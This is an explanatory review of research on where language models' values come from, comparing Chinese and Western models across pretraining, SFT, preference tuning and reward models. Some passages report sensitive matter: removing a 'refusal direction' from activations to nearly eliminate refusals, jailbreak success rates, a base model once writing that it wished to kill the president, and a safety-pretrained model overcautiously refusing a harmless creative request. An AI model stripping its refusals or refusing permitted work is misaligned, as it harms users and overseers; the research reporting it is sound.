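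The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 subjects such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o labeled each answer as supporting the subject, opposing it or neutral. If the question is whether to stop immigration, for example, "No, immigrants enrich our communities" counts as support for immigration. The researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the three labels, so each model has three shares per subject that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92% of them.

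Bhatia and colleagues then calculated two figures for each stance.

drift magnitude = share at the end of a training stage − share at the start

drift time = steps until the share is close to its highest or lowest point ÷ all steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. When the smaller Llama was trained on WildChat, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that nearly all of the change had happened after 9% of the training. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have been even faster.

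### Supervised fine-tuning changes both families in similar ways

The table shows how much SFT changed the neutral share of the smaller model in each family.

| Subject | Llama, WildChat | Qwen, WildChat | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | +0.58 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.66 | +0.59 | +0.14 | +0.21 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
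| Immigration | +0.38 | +0.36 | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | +0.14 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Average of all 11 subjects | +0.41 | +0.34 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The dataset affected the neutral share much more than the base model did. On average, training on WildChat instead of Alpaca raised the share by 0.38 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The change after WildChat training differed by only 0.07 between the two models, and the change after Alpaca training differed by less than 0.01.

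The models seem to have copied the habits of their training data. Of the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 62.8% were neutral, while 61.9% of the similar Alpaca examples were supportive. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free, the smaller Llama base model said it should be, but only in the first three months. The version tuned on WildChat answered, "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs", while the version tuned on Alpaca simply answered yes.

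This example also shows a weakness of the measure. GPT-4o was told to count answers as neutral if they avoided taking a position, so some of what looks like a change in values is a change in how the chatbot phrases its answers. A model that has learned this disclaimer could still favour one side on a forced-choice questionnaire. Most of the questions also come from fluent English speakers in the United States, Britain and Europe, so they may miss subjects on which Chinese and Western models differ more.

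### Whether Llama and Qwen end up closer together

Bhatia and colleagues don't report the distance between the two families. Drift magnitudes alone aren't enough to calculate it, because they measure how far each model moved but not where it started. However, the paper's later experiments allow a rough calculation for abortion.

In one of those experiments, further training lowered Qwen's neutral share by 0.88. A share can't fall below zero, so Qwen's must have been at least 0.88 after SFT on WildChat. By the same reasoning, Llama's was at least 0.86. The supporting and opposing shares fell in other experiments, so they must also have been above zero, which limits the neutral share to about 0.95 for Qwen and 0.92 for Llama. The two models' neutral shares were therefore at most about 0.09 apart after SFT. Subtracting the drifts in the table shows that the base models had been between 0.11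 and 0.24 apart, with Qwen more neutral.

On abortion, the same SFT brought Llama and Qwen closer together. On the other ten subjects, the limits are too wide to tell whether it did. On immigration, the two models' neutral shares rose by nearly the same amount, so any gap between them would have stayed almost unchanged.

For models first trained on Alpaca, the appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for Qwen and Llama, to two decimal places, on every subject in all the preference-tuning experiments. The drift times differ, so someone probably copied one table of magnitudes into the other by mistake.

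### When preference tuning changes a stance

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues applied three kinds of preference tuning: DPO, SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO), and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method often used for RLHF. They first used UltraFeedback, a common dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers.

On some subjects, preference tuning changed the stances much less than SFT had. SFT on WildChat had raised the smaller Llama's neutral share on abortion by 0.73, and preference tuning lowered it by only 0.05 to 0.13, depending on the method. But the researchers' summary, "minimal to no value drift", is too strong for climate change, where SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.25 and SimPO lowered it by 0.24.

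They attribute the generally small effect to the data. In UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected answers to a question mostly take the same position and differ in style or tone. The loss that DPO tries to reduce shows why this matters:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Training lowers the loss by making y₁ more likely relative to y₂. If both answers support immigration, the model can do this by learning the preferred answer's style, without changing its position.

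To test this explanation, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They then ran DPO twice, preferring the supporting answers in one run and the opposing answers in the other. The next table shows how much DPO increased the preferred stance in the two smaller models when applied after training on WildChat.

| Subject | Llama, support preferred | Qwen, support preferred | Llama, opposition preferred | Qwen, opposition preferred |
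|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.62 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.75 | +0.63 | +0.23 |
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Average of all 11 subjects | +0.42 | +0.44 | +0.49 | +0.23 |

Preference tuning can clearly change a model's stance on an issue when the preferred and rejected responses take different stances on it. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO only partly moves a model towards a stance that was rare after SFT, but Llama's opposition to abortion rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

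The table also shows that the same data affected the base models differently. Llama and Qwen moved about equally far towards support, but Llama moved twice as far towards opposition. Qwen can't simply have been slower to learn, or it would have lagged in both directions. Identical data can therefore widen the gap between two families as well as narrow it. On abortion, the opposing shares were at most 0.08 apart before this training and at least 0.23 apart afterwards.

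The comparison of methods is less reliable. With PPO, Llama's support for immigration changed by 0.02 at most. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that PPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model limited the change, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. But they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so DPO's larger effect may come partly from larger training steps. PPO also doesn't always preserve a stance. It raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54 in the duplicated Alpaca figures, whichever model family they belong to.

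### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

Another kind of test found differences that persisted through shared training. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness. They described situations such as a friend asking how a cake tasted, and gave the speaker's private rating out of five stars. The model chose from eight remarks, consisting of four descriptions and their negations.

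They then fitted a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker gives each possible remark u a total utility:

U(u) = ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)

The first part, informational utility, is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true rating. Social utility is the rating the listener infers on average, since a higher rating is nicer to hear. Presentational utility is higher when the remark makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights ω show how much each part matters, and the speaker usually, but not always, chooses the remark with the highest weighted total.

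Suppose the cake deserves one star. These figures are invented, and they leave out the presentational part.

| Remark | Chance the listener infers one star | Average rating inferred | Total if ω_inf = 0.7, ω_soc = 0.3 | Total if both are 0.5 | Total if ω_inf = 0.3, ω_soc = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.4 | −0.12 | 0.60 | 1.32 |
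| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 4.8 | −1.78 | 0.10 | 1.98 |

A speaker who cares mostly about information says the cake was terrible, and one who cares mostly about feelings calls it amazing. A speaker who gives the two equal weight says it was "not amazing", the kind of indirect remark people choose when they want to be both honest and kind. Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights that best explain a language model's choices.

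They also estimated φ, the balance between kindness and informativeness that the speaker wants to project, which ranges from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

### Qwen and Llama kept different profiles

Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, which gave eight combinations. One dataset was UltraFeedback, and the other was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. Before applying DPO or PPO, they ran SFT on the preferred answers.

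In all the combinations, Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to how the speaker comes across. It also usually gave less weight to the listener's feelings, although that difference was smaller. Tuning on UltraFeedback made both families more informative than tuning on HH-RLHF did, while HH-RLHF made both give more weight to feelings. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference tuning, but the families' overall profiles did not converge.

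In the one exception, whether the difference between Qwen and Llama remained depended on the tuning method. After PPO, φ was about 0.7 for both families on both datasets. After DPO, it was almost 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama, although Llama still leaned towards information.

The φ of 0.7 is also higher than in human participants, who had a φ of 0.49 when asked to be informative and 0.37 when asked to be kind. Both families may therefore share a bias towards seeming frank. The comparison is loose, though, because the people were given a goal and the models were not, and the people rated on a different scale.

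These differences are hard to trace to pretraining, mainly because the models that Murthy and colleagues call base models were assistants that Alibaba and Meta had already tuned. Qwen's greater weight on information could come from its pretraining corpus, as the researchers suspect, or from Alibaba's SFT. The researchers then trained both models on the same data, but with only one pass at each stage, which may not have been enough to remove either influence.

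### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced a difference between reward models back to the raw base models. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further, so it may keep preferences from that model.

One study tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. It had the models score many possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It then used a psychological dictionary to sort the words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

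Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the words' meaning affects the rankings. The differences were medium-sized and only relative, since Llama-based models also ranked communion words highly. On average, their ten highest-ranked answers included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

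The raw base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to 82 nouns. This is direct evidence that the difference existed before either company's post-training, at least for these two models.

### The reward hidden in the difference between two models

Christian and colleagues also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

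average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)

KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, and β controls how much the reward counts. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by a factor that grows with its reward r:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, and Z(x) scales the results so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

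r(x,y) = (1/β) [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers rank highest. (The paper's version has β where this one has 1/β, which changes only the scale.) The formula works for nearly any two models. With Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama, even though nobody trained Llama that way.

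In practice, the plain difference gives too much importance to answers that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. For example, if Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and Llama gives it 0.20, the score is 0.11 × 2.30, or about 0.25. A meaningless string with probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten million has twice the difference in logarithms, but its score is practically zero.

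In the comparison of the tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Greater capability alone is therefore unlikely to remove this difference in the larger models of a family.

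### How much preference data narrowed the gap

The researchers also trained their own reward models from tuned Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed for roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stopped shrinking. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was meant to preserve the original model's abilities and may have preserved its preferences too.

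An appendix adds Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The reward model built on it leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. Its distance from Llama's did not shrink during training on 106,000 pairs and, if anything, grew.

Gemma's reward models also favoured communion relative to Llama's, and both base models are American, so the results don't fit a simple contrast between Chinese collectivism and American individualism. Qwen's preference for communion may not come from pretraining, because the Qwen reward model started from Alibaba's tuned release, whereas the researchers tested the raw base versions of Llama and Gemma. The results for single words also need some caution, because the Qwen reward model's highest-scoring answers across the whole vocabulary after training included "Create" and "Learning", which have no obvious connection with relationships.

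A chatbot doesn't automatically pick up the preferences of the reward model used to train it. Ryan and colleagues found that a chatbot did not adopt its reward model's opinions about countries. Christian and colleagues show what training on their reward models' scores would encourage, but they did not train a chatbot this way to see whether it came to favour freedom or love.

### Olmo 3 at each stage

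Because Olmo 3 has public versions from every training stage, researchers can check which stages affect its values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels measured the values of the 7-billion-parameter assistant throughout its training. Their longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes a test of 43,960 requests, each involving a choice between two of 265 values. An AI judge rated how strongly each answer favoured the two values, and the researchers combined the ratings into one ranking per stage.

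Olmo had two rounds of SFT, first on examples with written reasoning and then on ordinary assistant answers. The ranking changed considerably in the second round and again during DPO. It changed less in the first round and least during the final reinforcement learning. Safety-related values, such as sensitivity to trauma, rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

This result agrees with *Value Drifts* about SFT but not about ordinary preference data. The Allen Institute's preference pairs count as ordinary because it did not design them to reverse Olmo's values. A value gap may explain the difference. The answers in preference pairs can take the same position on abortion but differ in how willingly they help with risky requests. Tuning on such pairs would change a model's caution but not its stance on abortion. Sun and colleagues found that much of the change in values correlated with how often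 the model refused, so their ranking partly measures refusal.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options, a trait that has little to do with refusal. It found no systematic change from either DPO or reinforcement learning, although some individual estimates changed a good deal. Whether a study finds that preference tuning changes values depends on which values it measures.

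The reinforcement learning result also helps to explain why some training barely changes a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues attributed PPO's weak effect to its penalty for moving away from the earlier model. But according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo's reinforcement learning had no such penalty. It rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to math problems. Sun and colleagues think this is why the values hardly changed, which seems plausible because a correct calculation earns the same reward whatever the model's views.

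Olmo was trained in only one sequence of stages, so the effects of each stage can't be separated completely. DPO might have lowered the safety values less if SFT had not first raised them. Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing five sequences and usually using balanced data in the earlier stages, so that models entered the last stage with no strong preference for either side. No one has published a similar comparison for Olmo. Its stages also used different amounts of data, with about 2.2 million examples in the second round of SFT and 260,000 pairs in DPO.

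### How SFT can set values that still differ by base

The claims that SFT sets a model's values and that models inherit values from their base can both be true because they are based on different measurements. Bhatia and colleagues measured how far each model moved, while Murthy and colleagues and Christian and colleagues measured how far apart the models remained. Suppose a Chinese base scores 58 for tradition and a Western one 50, and the same SFT lowers both by 20 points. SFT has then changed each model by far more than the difference between the bases, but the 8-point gap that remains comes entirely from the bases.

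The studies also started at different points and tested different things.

| Study | Starting models | What it measured | What shared training did to differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Raw Llama and Qwen bases | Stances in written answers | SFT narrowed the gap on abortion, and DPO could widen it again |
| Murthy and colleagues | Tuned Llama and Qwen releases | The balance between honesty and kindness | Most differences remained |
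| Christian and colleagues | Tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen releases | Reward models' rankings of words | More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not between Llama and Qwen |

WildChat contains many conversations about contested subjects, mostly with neutral answers, so a model can learn to respond neutrally directly from these examples. The preference datasets probably contain far less about whether freedom matters more than love, and a model's preference is unlikely to change much when its training examples seldom address it. This would explain why a Chinese and a Western model can give the same careful answer about abortion and still differ in less obvious ways.

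In all three studies, some effects of earlier training persisted through preference tuning. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, that earlier training was SFT on known data. In the other two, it was all the training the developer had done before release, and only the test of raw Llama and Gemma separates pretraining from the developer's other training.

Starting Qwen and Llama from raw bases would fix this, but the SFT needed first may introduce its own values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a possible solution. The researchers took 50,000 examples from a public SFT dataset and had a Qwen model flag any relevant to a list of 66 values. They removed the flagged examples and trained several base models on 19,748 of the rest before applying DPO. The filter depends on one model's judgement, and even examples about cooking or code can teach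 a cautious tone. But if Qwen and Llama still differed in their preference for freedom or love after this training, neither Alibaba's nor Meta's assistant tuning could be the reason.

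## Assistant text and other models' outputs inside base checkpoints

Starting Qwen and Llama from raw bases leaves out each developer's post-training, but perhaps not assistant text. Developers also put instructions and chatbot answers into the pretraining corpus, and Alibaba has done so since at least Qwen2 in 2024. If a Chinese and a Western base model give similar answers, the reason may be that Chinese and Western people write similar things, or that both models learned from the same chatbots' answers.

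### What Alibaba adds to Qwen's pretraining text

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) says that Alibaba mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining to make the model better at following instructions. Alibaba also used existing Qwen models to filter the corpus and write some of it. Earlier Qwen models were pretrained on instruction data too, which affects how to read the small change that Ryan and colleagues found between Qwen1.5-7B and its chat version. Alibaba's tuning may have had little effect on the model's opinions, or the base model may already have answered somewhat like an assistant.

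Tuned models had a larger role in the next generation. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical version of it generated pretraining text, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and reward models filtered the results. The standards behind one generation's preference tuning therefore helped determine the next base model's training data. Comparisons between base and post-trained checkpoints assume that those standards enter only after pretraining.

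Alibaba also used tuned Qwen2 models to score the rest of the corpus for quality and sort it by subject. It then cut the share of social media, shopping and entertainment pages and raised the share of science and technology. That makes sense for a model that should be good at mathematics, but many people argue about family and religion on social media, so even the human-written part of the corpus is not a neutral sample of what people write.

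According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to write "trillions of text tokens" of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for Qwen3's pretraining. Even two trillion would be over 5% of the 36-trillion-token corpus. The second of three pretraining stages covered about five trillion tokens and had a higher share of synthetic text than the first.

Much of this text is technical and may contain few opinions. But training on equations worked in a chatbot's style still teaches the model to answer as an assistant, and the model may have learned from other text which views on abortion assistants tend to express.

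This weakens a finding that looked like good evidence that values form before tuning. The outputs of the base version of Qwen2.5-32B already defended universalism and criticised power, much like those of finished assistants. That profile came before Qwen2.5's own tuning, but it could have come partly from text generated by Alibaba's previous assistant.

Less is public about the newest base models. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training, a late part of pretraining with more specialised data. A tuned Qwen model wrote questions and answers based on web pages, and other examples came from models completing programming tasks through several agent programs. One of these was Anthropic's Claude Code, but Claude didn't necessarily write those examples, because such programs can run other models. Qwen's model card for the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base doesn't describe the data. A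 user who asked Qwen whether the 9B base had received any assistant training said that its card lists both pre-training and post-training.

### DeepSeek's account of its bases

DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It also noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, and the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If this account is right, V3-Base's training data is closer to human text than that of Qwen's base models, but still includes some chatbot text.

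For V4, DeepSeek expanded the same data to more than 32 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it removed web pages that software had generated in bulk, because training on too much model output can make models worse. Such a filter would catch a site with thousands of generated product pages, but probably not a forum post containing one pasted ChatGPT answer. During mid-training, DeepSeek also added agentic data (records of tasks completed in several steps with tools). DeepSeek doesn't report what share of the corpus was written by models, and it doesn't repeat the claim about avoiding synthetic text when it describes the V4 data.

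Developers outside China also include assistant-style and model-written text in pretraining. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an American model for which DatologyAI generated over eight trillion tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Rephrasing may preserve the original writer's opinion, but the wording comes from a model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from a Korean developer, describes adding SFT-style examples late in pretraining and using text written by other developers' open models. A Western base model is therefore not automatically a clean control for a Chinese one.

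### Base models that answer like assistants

Qwen2's base models reliably follow chat templates, including the one from Qwen1.5, and reportedly score close to their tuned versions on standard benchmarks. The scores are weaker evidence of assistant training than instruction-following tests, since any base model learns facts and mathematics during pretraining. In a Hugging Face discussion started by djstrong, *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, one user noted that Qwen's base models scored about 40 on an instruction-following test, compared with the 15 or so the user expected from an ordinary base model. In another example from the discussion, a Qwen base model given only "What is love?" produced a multiple-choice exercise and then an exchange between "Human" and "Assistant".

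DeepSeek-V3.1-Base can also write in an assistant's voice. In an informal test, a user asked it in chat format how to make money quickly, and it listed tips such as freelancing and selling unwanted items. When the prompt imitated a programmer's request to Claude 3.5 Haiku and offered to grant it one wish, the model replied that it was an AI language model without personal wishes. Post-trained chatbots, including DeepSeek R1, give similar answers when asked about their goals. Since the base model gave one too, such a disclaimer doesn't have to come from the developer's own tuning.

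The tester picked each example from two to ten attempts, so the examples show what the base model can produce rather than what it usually produces. In one discarded attempt, the model wrote that it wished to kill the president. The model had learned to imitate several kinds of speaker, and the prompt helped determine which one appeared.

### Refusals before safety training

The clearest early evidence comes from a September 2024 experiment on whether base models refuse harmful requests. Researchers gave 100 such requests, formatted as a conversation, to Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and the original LLaMA (7 billion). They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%.

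The researchers also looked for what produced the refusals inside the models. They used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, and subtracted a model's average activations on the harmless ones from its average on the harmful ones. The result, r, is a direction in the space of activations. To remove it from an activation c, they calculated

c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. This leaves everything in c except the part that points along r. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma bases, while adding it made all three base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests. Directions taken from the Qwen and Gemma chat models also worked in their bases, which suggests that tuning had strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

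Refusals alone don't show that the bases had copied ChatGPT, because the original LLaMA refused about half of the requests and its corpus predates ChatGPT. Unlike the polished refusals from Qwen and Gemma, LLaMA's were short and blunt. It sometimes replied that it didn't understand the request, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop it from refusing. Pythia-12B, another base trained on older text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt also described a polite, helpful assistant. A base model can therefore refuse because a refusal is a likely continuation of the prompt, even if no modern chatbot wrote any of its training text. The style of the Qwen and Gemma refusals is better evidence of chatbot text than their frequency. The comparison with LLaMA is still imperfect, because Google had also filtered unsafe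 text out of Gemma's corpus and the original LLaMA was less capable.

Later experiments changed the pretraining data directly. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues filtered 600 billion tokens and added synthetic safety text, including dialogues in which harmful requests are refused. Attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two base models pretrained with added safety reflections.

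These experiments show that pretraining data can produce behaviour that people usually credit to post-training. They concern safety, though, and nobody has run the same test on attitudes to divorce or obedience. The effects can also be broader than intended. *Beyond Safe Data* describes the model from *Safety Pretraining* declining to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, a kind of excessive caution also seen in tuned assistants.

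### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers could also have trained directly on the outputs of Western assistants. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

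If these figures are right, the amount of text is large for post-training. Anthropic attributes 29 million exchanges to Alibaba, which used just over a million SFT examples for Qwen2.5. The same text would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, it would be less than 0.1% of Qwen3's corpus. But Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service more easily than it can establish which of them a competitor trained on.

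In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. The three US agencies accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say that DeepSeek used such data for R1 and V3, and that Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve programming, customer-service dialogue and other skills.

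In their advisory, the agencies say DeepSeek's distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. Neither could have contributed to the first R1, released in January 2025. The list may also cover data used for later versions, but the agencies don't explain the discrepancy.

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. Its researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). They accepted that R1's base model had learned from AI-written text on the web. Their denial doesn't cover other kinds of examples or other companies' models.

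Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on Anthropic's letter when the Chinese newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Anthropic also describes distillation as legitimate in itself, and notes that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. DeepSeek distilled its own models in the final tuning of V4, training one model to match several specialist models, so the word "distillation" in a technical report is not evidence of Western influence.

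The alleged campaigns also came too late to explain many results for Qwen. Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024 and the first Qwen3 models in early 2025, while the agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025 and Anthropic's figures cover the spring of 2026. Similarities between those models and Western assistants need another explanation, such as chatbot text on the web or earlier, undocumented distillation.

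It's also unclear how much of an assistant's values would transfer through distillation. The R1-distilled Llama models learned R1's style of reasoning but, in one large test, hardly any of its censorship. Training mostly on programming examples may transfer little of Claude's attitude to authority, while customer-service dialogues could transfer more of its manner. Developers may also now be getting less of this data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the amount harvested by around 90 to 99%.

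### How each source distorts the comparison

A simple model shows what assistant text can do to the base stage:

b = (1 − λ)h + λa

Here b is the base model's score on some value, h is the score that human text alone would have produced, and a is the score typical of assistant text. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the assistant text affects the base model's answers. It can differ from the share of such text in the corpus, because text seen late in training counts for more, and a prompt in chat format makes assistant-like answers more likely.

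In a hypothetical example, human text would give a Chinese base model a score of 60 for tradition and a Western one 50, but assistant text pulls both towards 30.

| | Chinese model | Western model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, human text only | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Base, λ = 0.5 for both | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Base, λ = 0.5 for the Chinese model and 0.2 for the Western one | 45 | 46 | −1 |
| After tuning | 32 | 31 | 1 |

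With clean bases, a researcher would see a gap of 10 points shrink to 1 and correctly conclude that assistant training had removed a difference. With the unequal weights in the third row, the gap is close to zero at both stages, so the researcher would probably conclude that the two corpora expressed similar values. The effect of tuning on the Chinese model would also look too small, at 13 points instead of 28.

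Chatbot text on the web is the most likely cause of such false agreement. Both sets of developers collect pages from the same web, which contains answers from a few popular assistants. The resulting shared bias appears in the base models, so it looks like common human culture. State-scripted text can also make base models agree, but mainly about China and mainly in Chinese.

Deliberately added synthetic data can widen or narrow the gap, depending on which model wrote it. According to Alibaba's reports, its own models wrote the data, so Western values would enter this way only if those models had already learned them. The text may also carry the effects of Alibaba's tuning. Suppose human text would give both bases a score of 50, but the Chinese developer's assistant scores 50 and the Western developer's scores 30. With λ at 0.5 for both, the bases score 50 and 40. The 10-point gap comes entirely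 from earlier tuning, but it would appear in a stage comparison as an effect of pretraining.

Distillation in post-training makes the tuned models more alike but leaves the current base model unchanged. Comparing the base and tuned models would correctly place the change after pretraining, but it couldn't show whether the Chinese developer had chosen similar values or copied them. Distillation can also affect the next base model. If Claude's answers shaped a tuned Qwen model, and that model then wrote pretraining text, the next Qwen base would learn from Claude indirectly.

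### Testing how much assistant text matters

Anyone with the weights can start by asking a base model the same questions twice, having it answer as an assistant in a chat and as a person in an interview. The two sets of answers should differ if assistant text strongly affects the chat answers. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' participant test, the Qwen3-14B base came much closer to Americans' answers than the tuned model did, so it was evidently not just imitating an assistant. Their interview format is therefore safer for Qwen than a chat template, although it can't remove everything the model learned from synthetic text.

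Early pretraining checkpoints would allow a stronger test. If a base model's answers on religion or hierarchy moved sharply towards those of assistants when the developer added instruction data, that data would be the most likely cause. Olmo 3's public checkpoints make this test possible for a Western model. For Qwen3, researchers would need a checkpoint from before the second pretraining stage, when Alibaba says it raised the share of synthetic text. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because raising the share suggests that the earlier data already contained some.

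Researchers can also use models whose corpora end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as Pythia and the original LLaMA. If newer Western base models are closer to assistants than these are, chatbot text may be the reason, though the newer models also differ in size and in the rest of their data. The Qwen and DeepSeek families both began after ChatGPT, so neither includes a model from before its release. The LLaMA refusals also show that a model trained on an older corpus can still play a cautious assistant when the prompt suggests one.

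Fully open models let researchers inspect the training text. *K2-V2* (2025) breaks down its corpus, which includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers written by a tuned Mistral model. A team could pretrain two small models on this corpus, one with those answers and one with the documents they came from instead, and give both the WVS before any tuning. The difference between their survey responses would directly estimate how far assistant-written text moves a base model's values. Repeating the experiment with answers from a tuned Qwen model would show whether the effect depends on who made the assistant.

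Until Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes a training corpus, DeepSeek-V3-Base is probably the best Chinese base model for comparing values before and after post-training, because its developer says it did not deliberately include synthetic data. Testing a Qwen base model as well would be a useful check. If V3-Base differed from Western base models on a value and Qwen didn't, the synthetic text in Qwen's training data could be one reason Qwen matched them.
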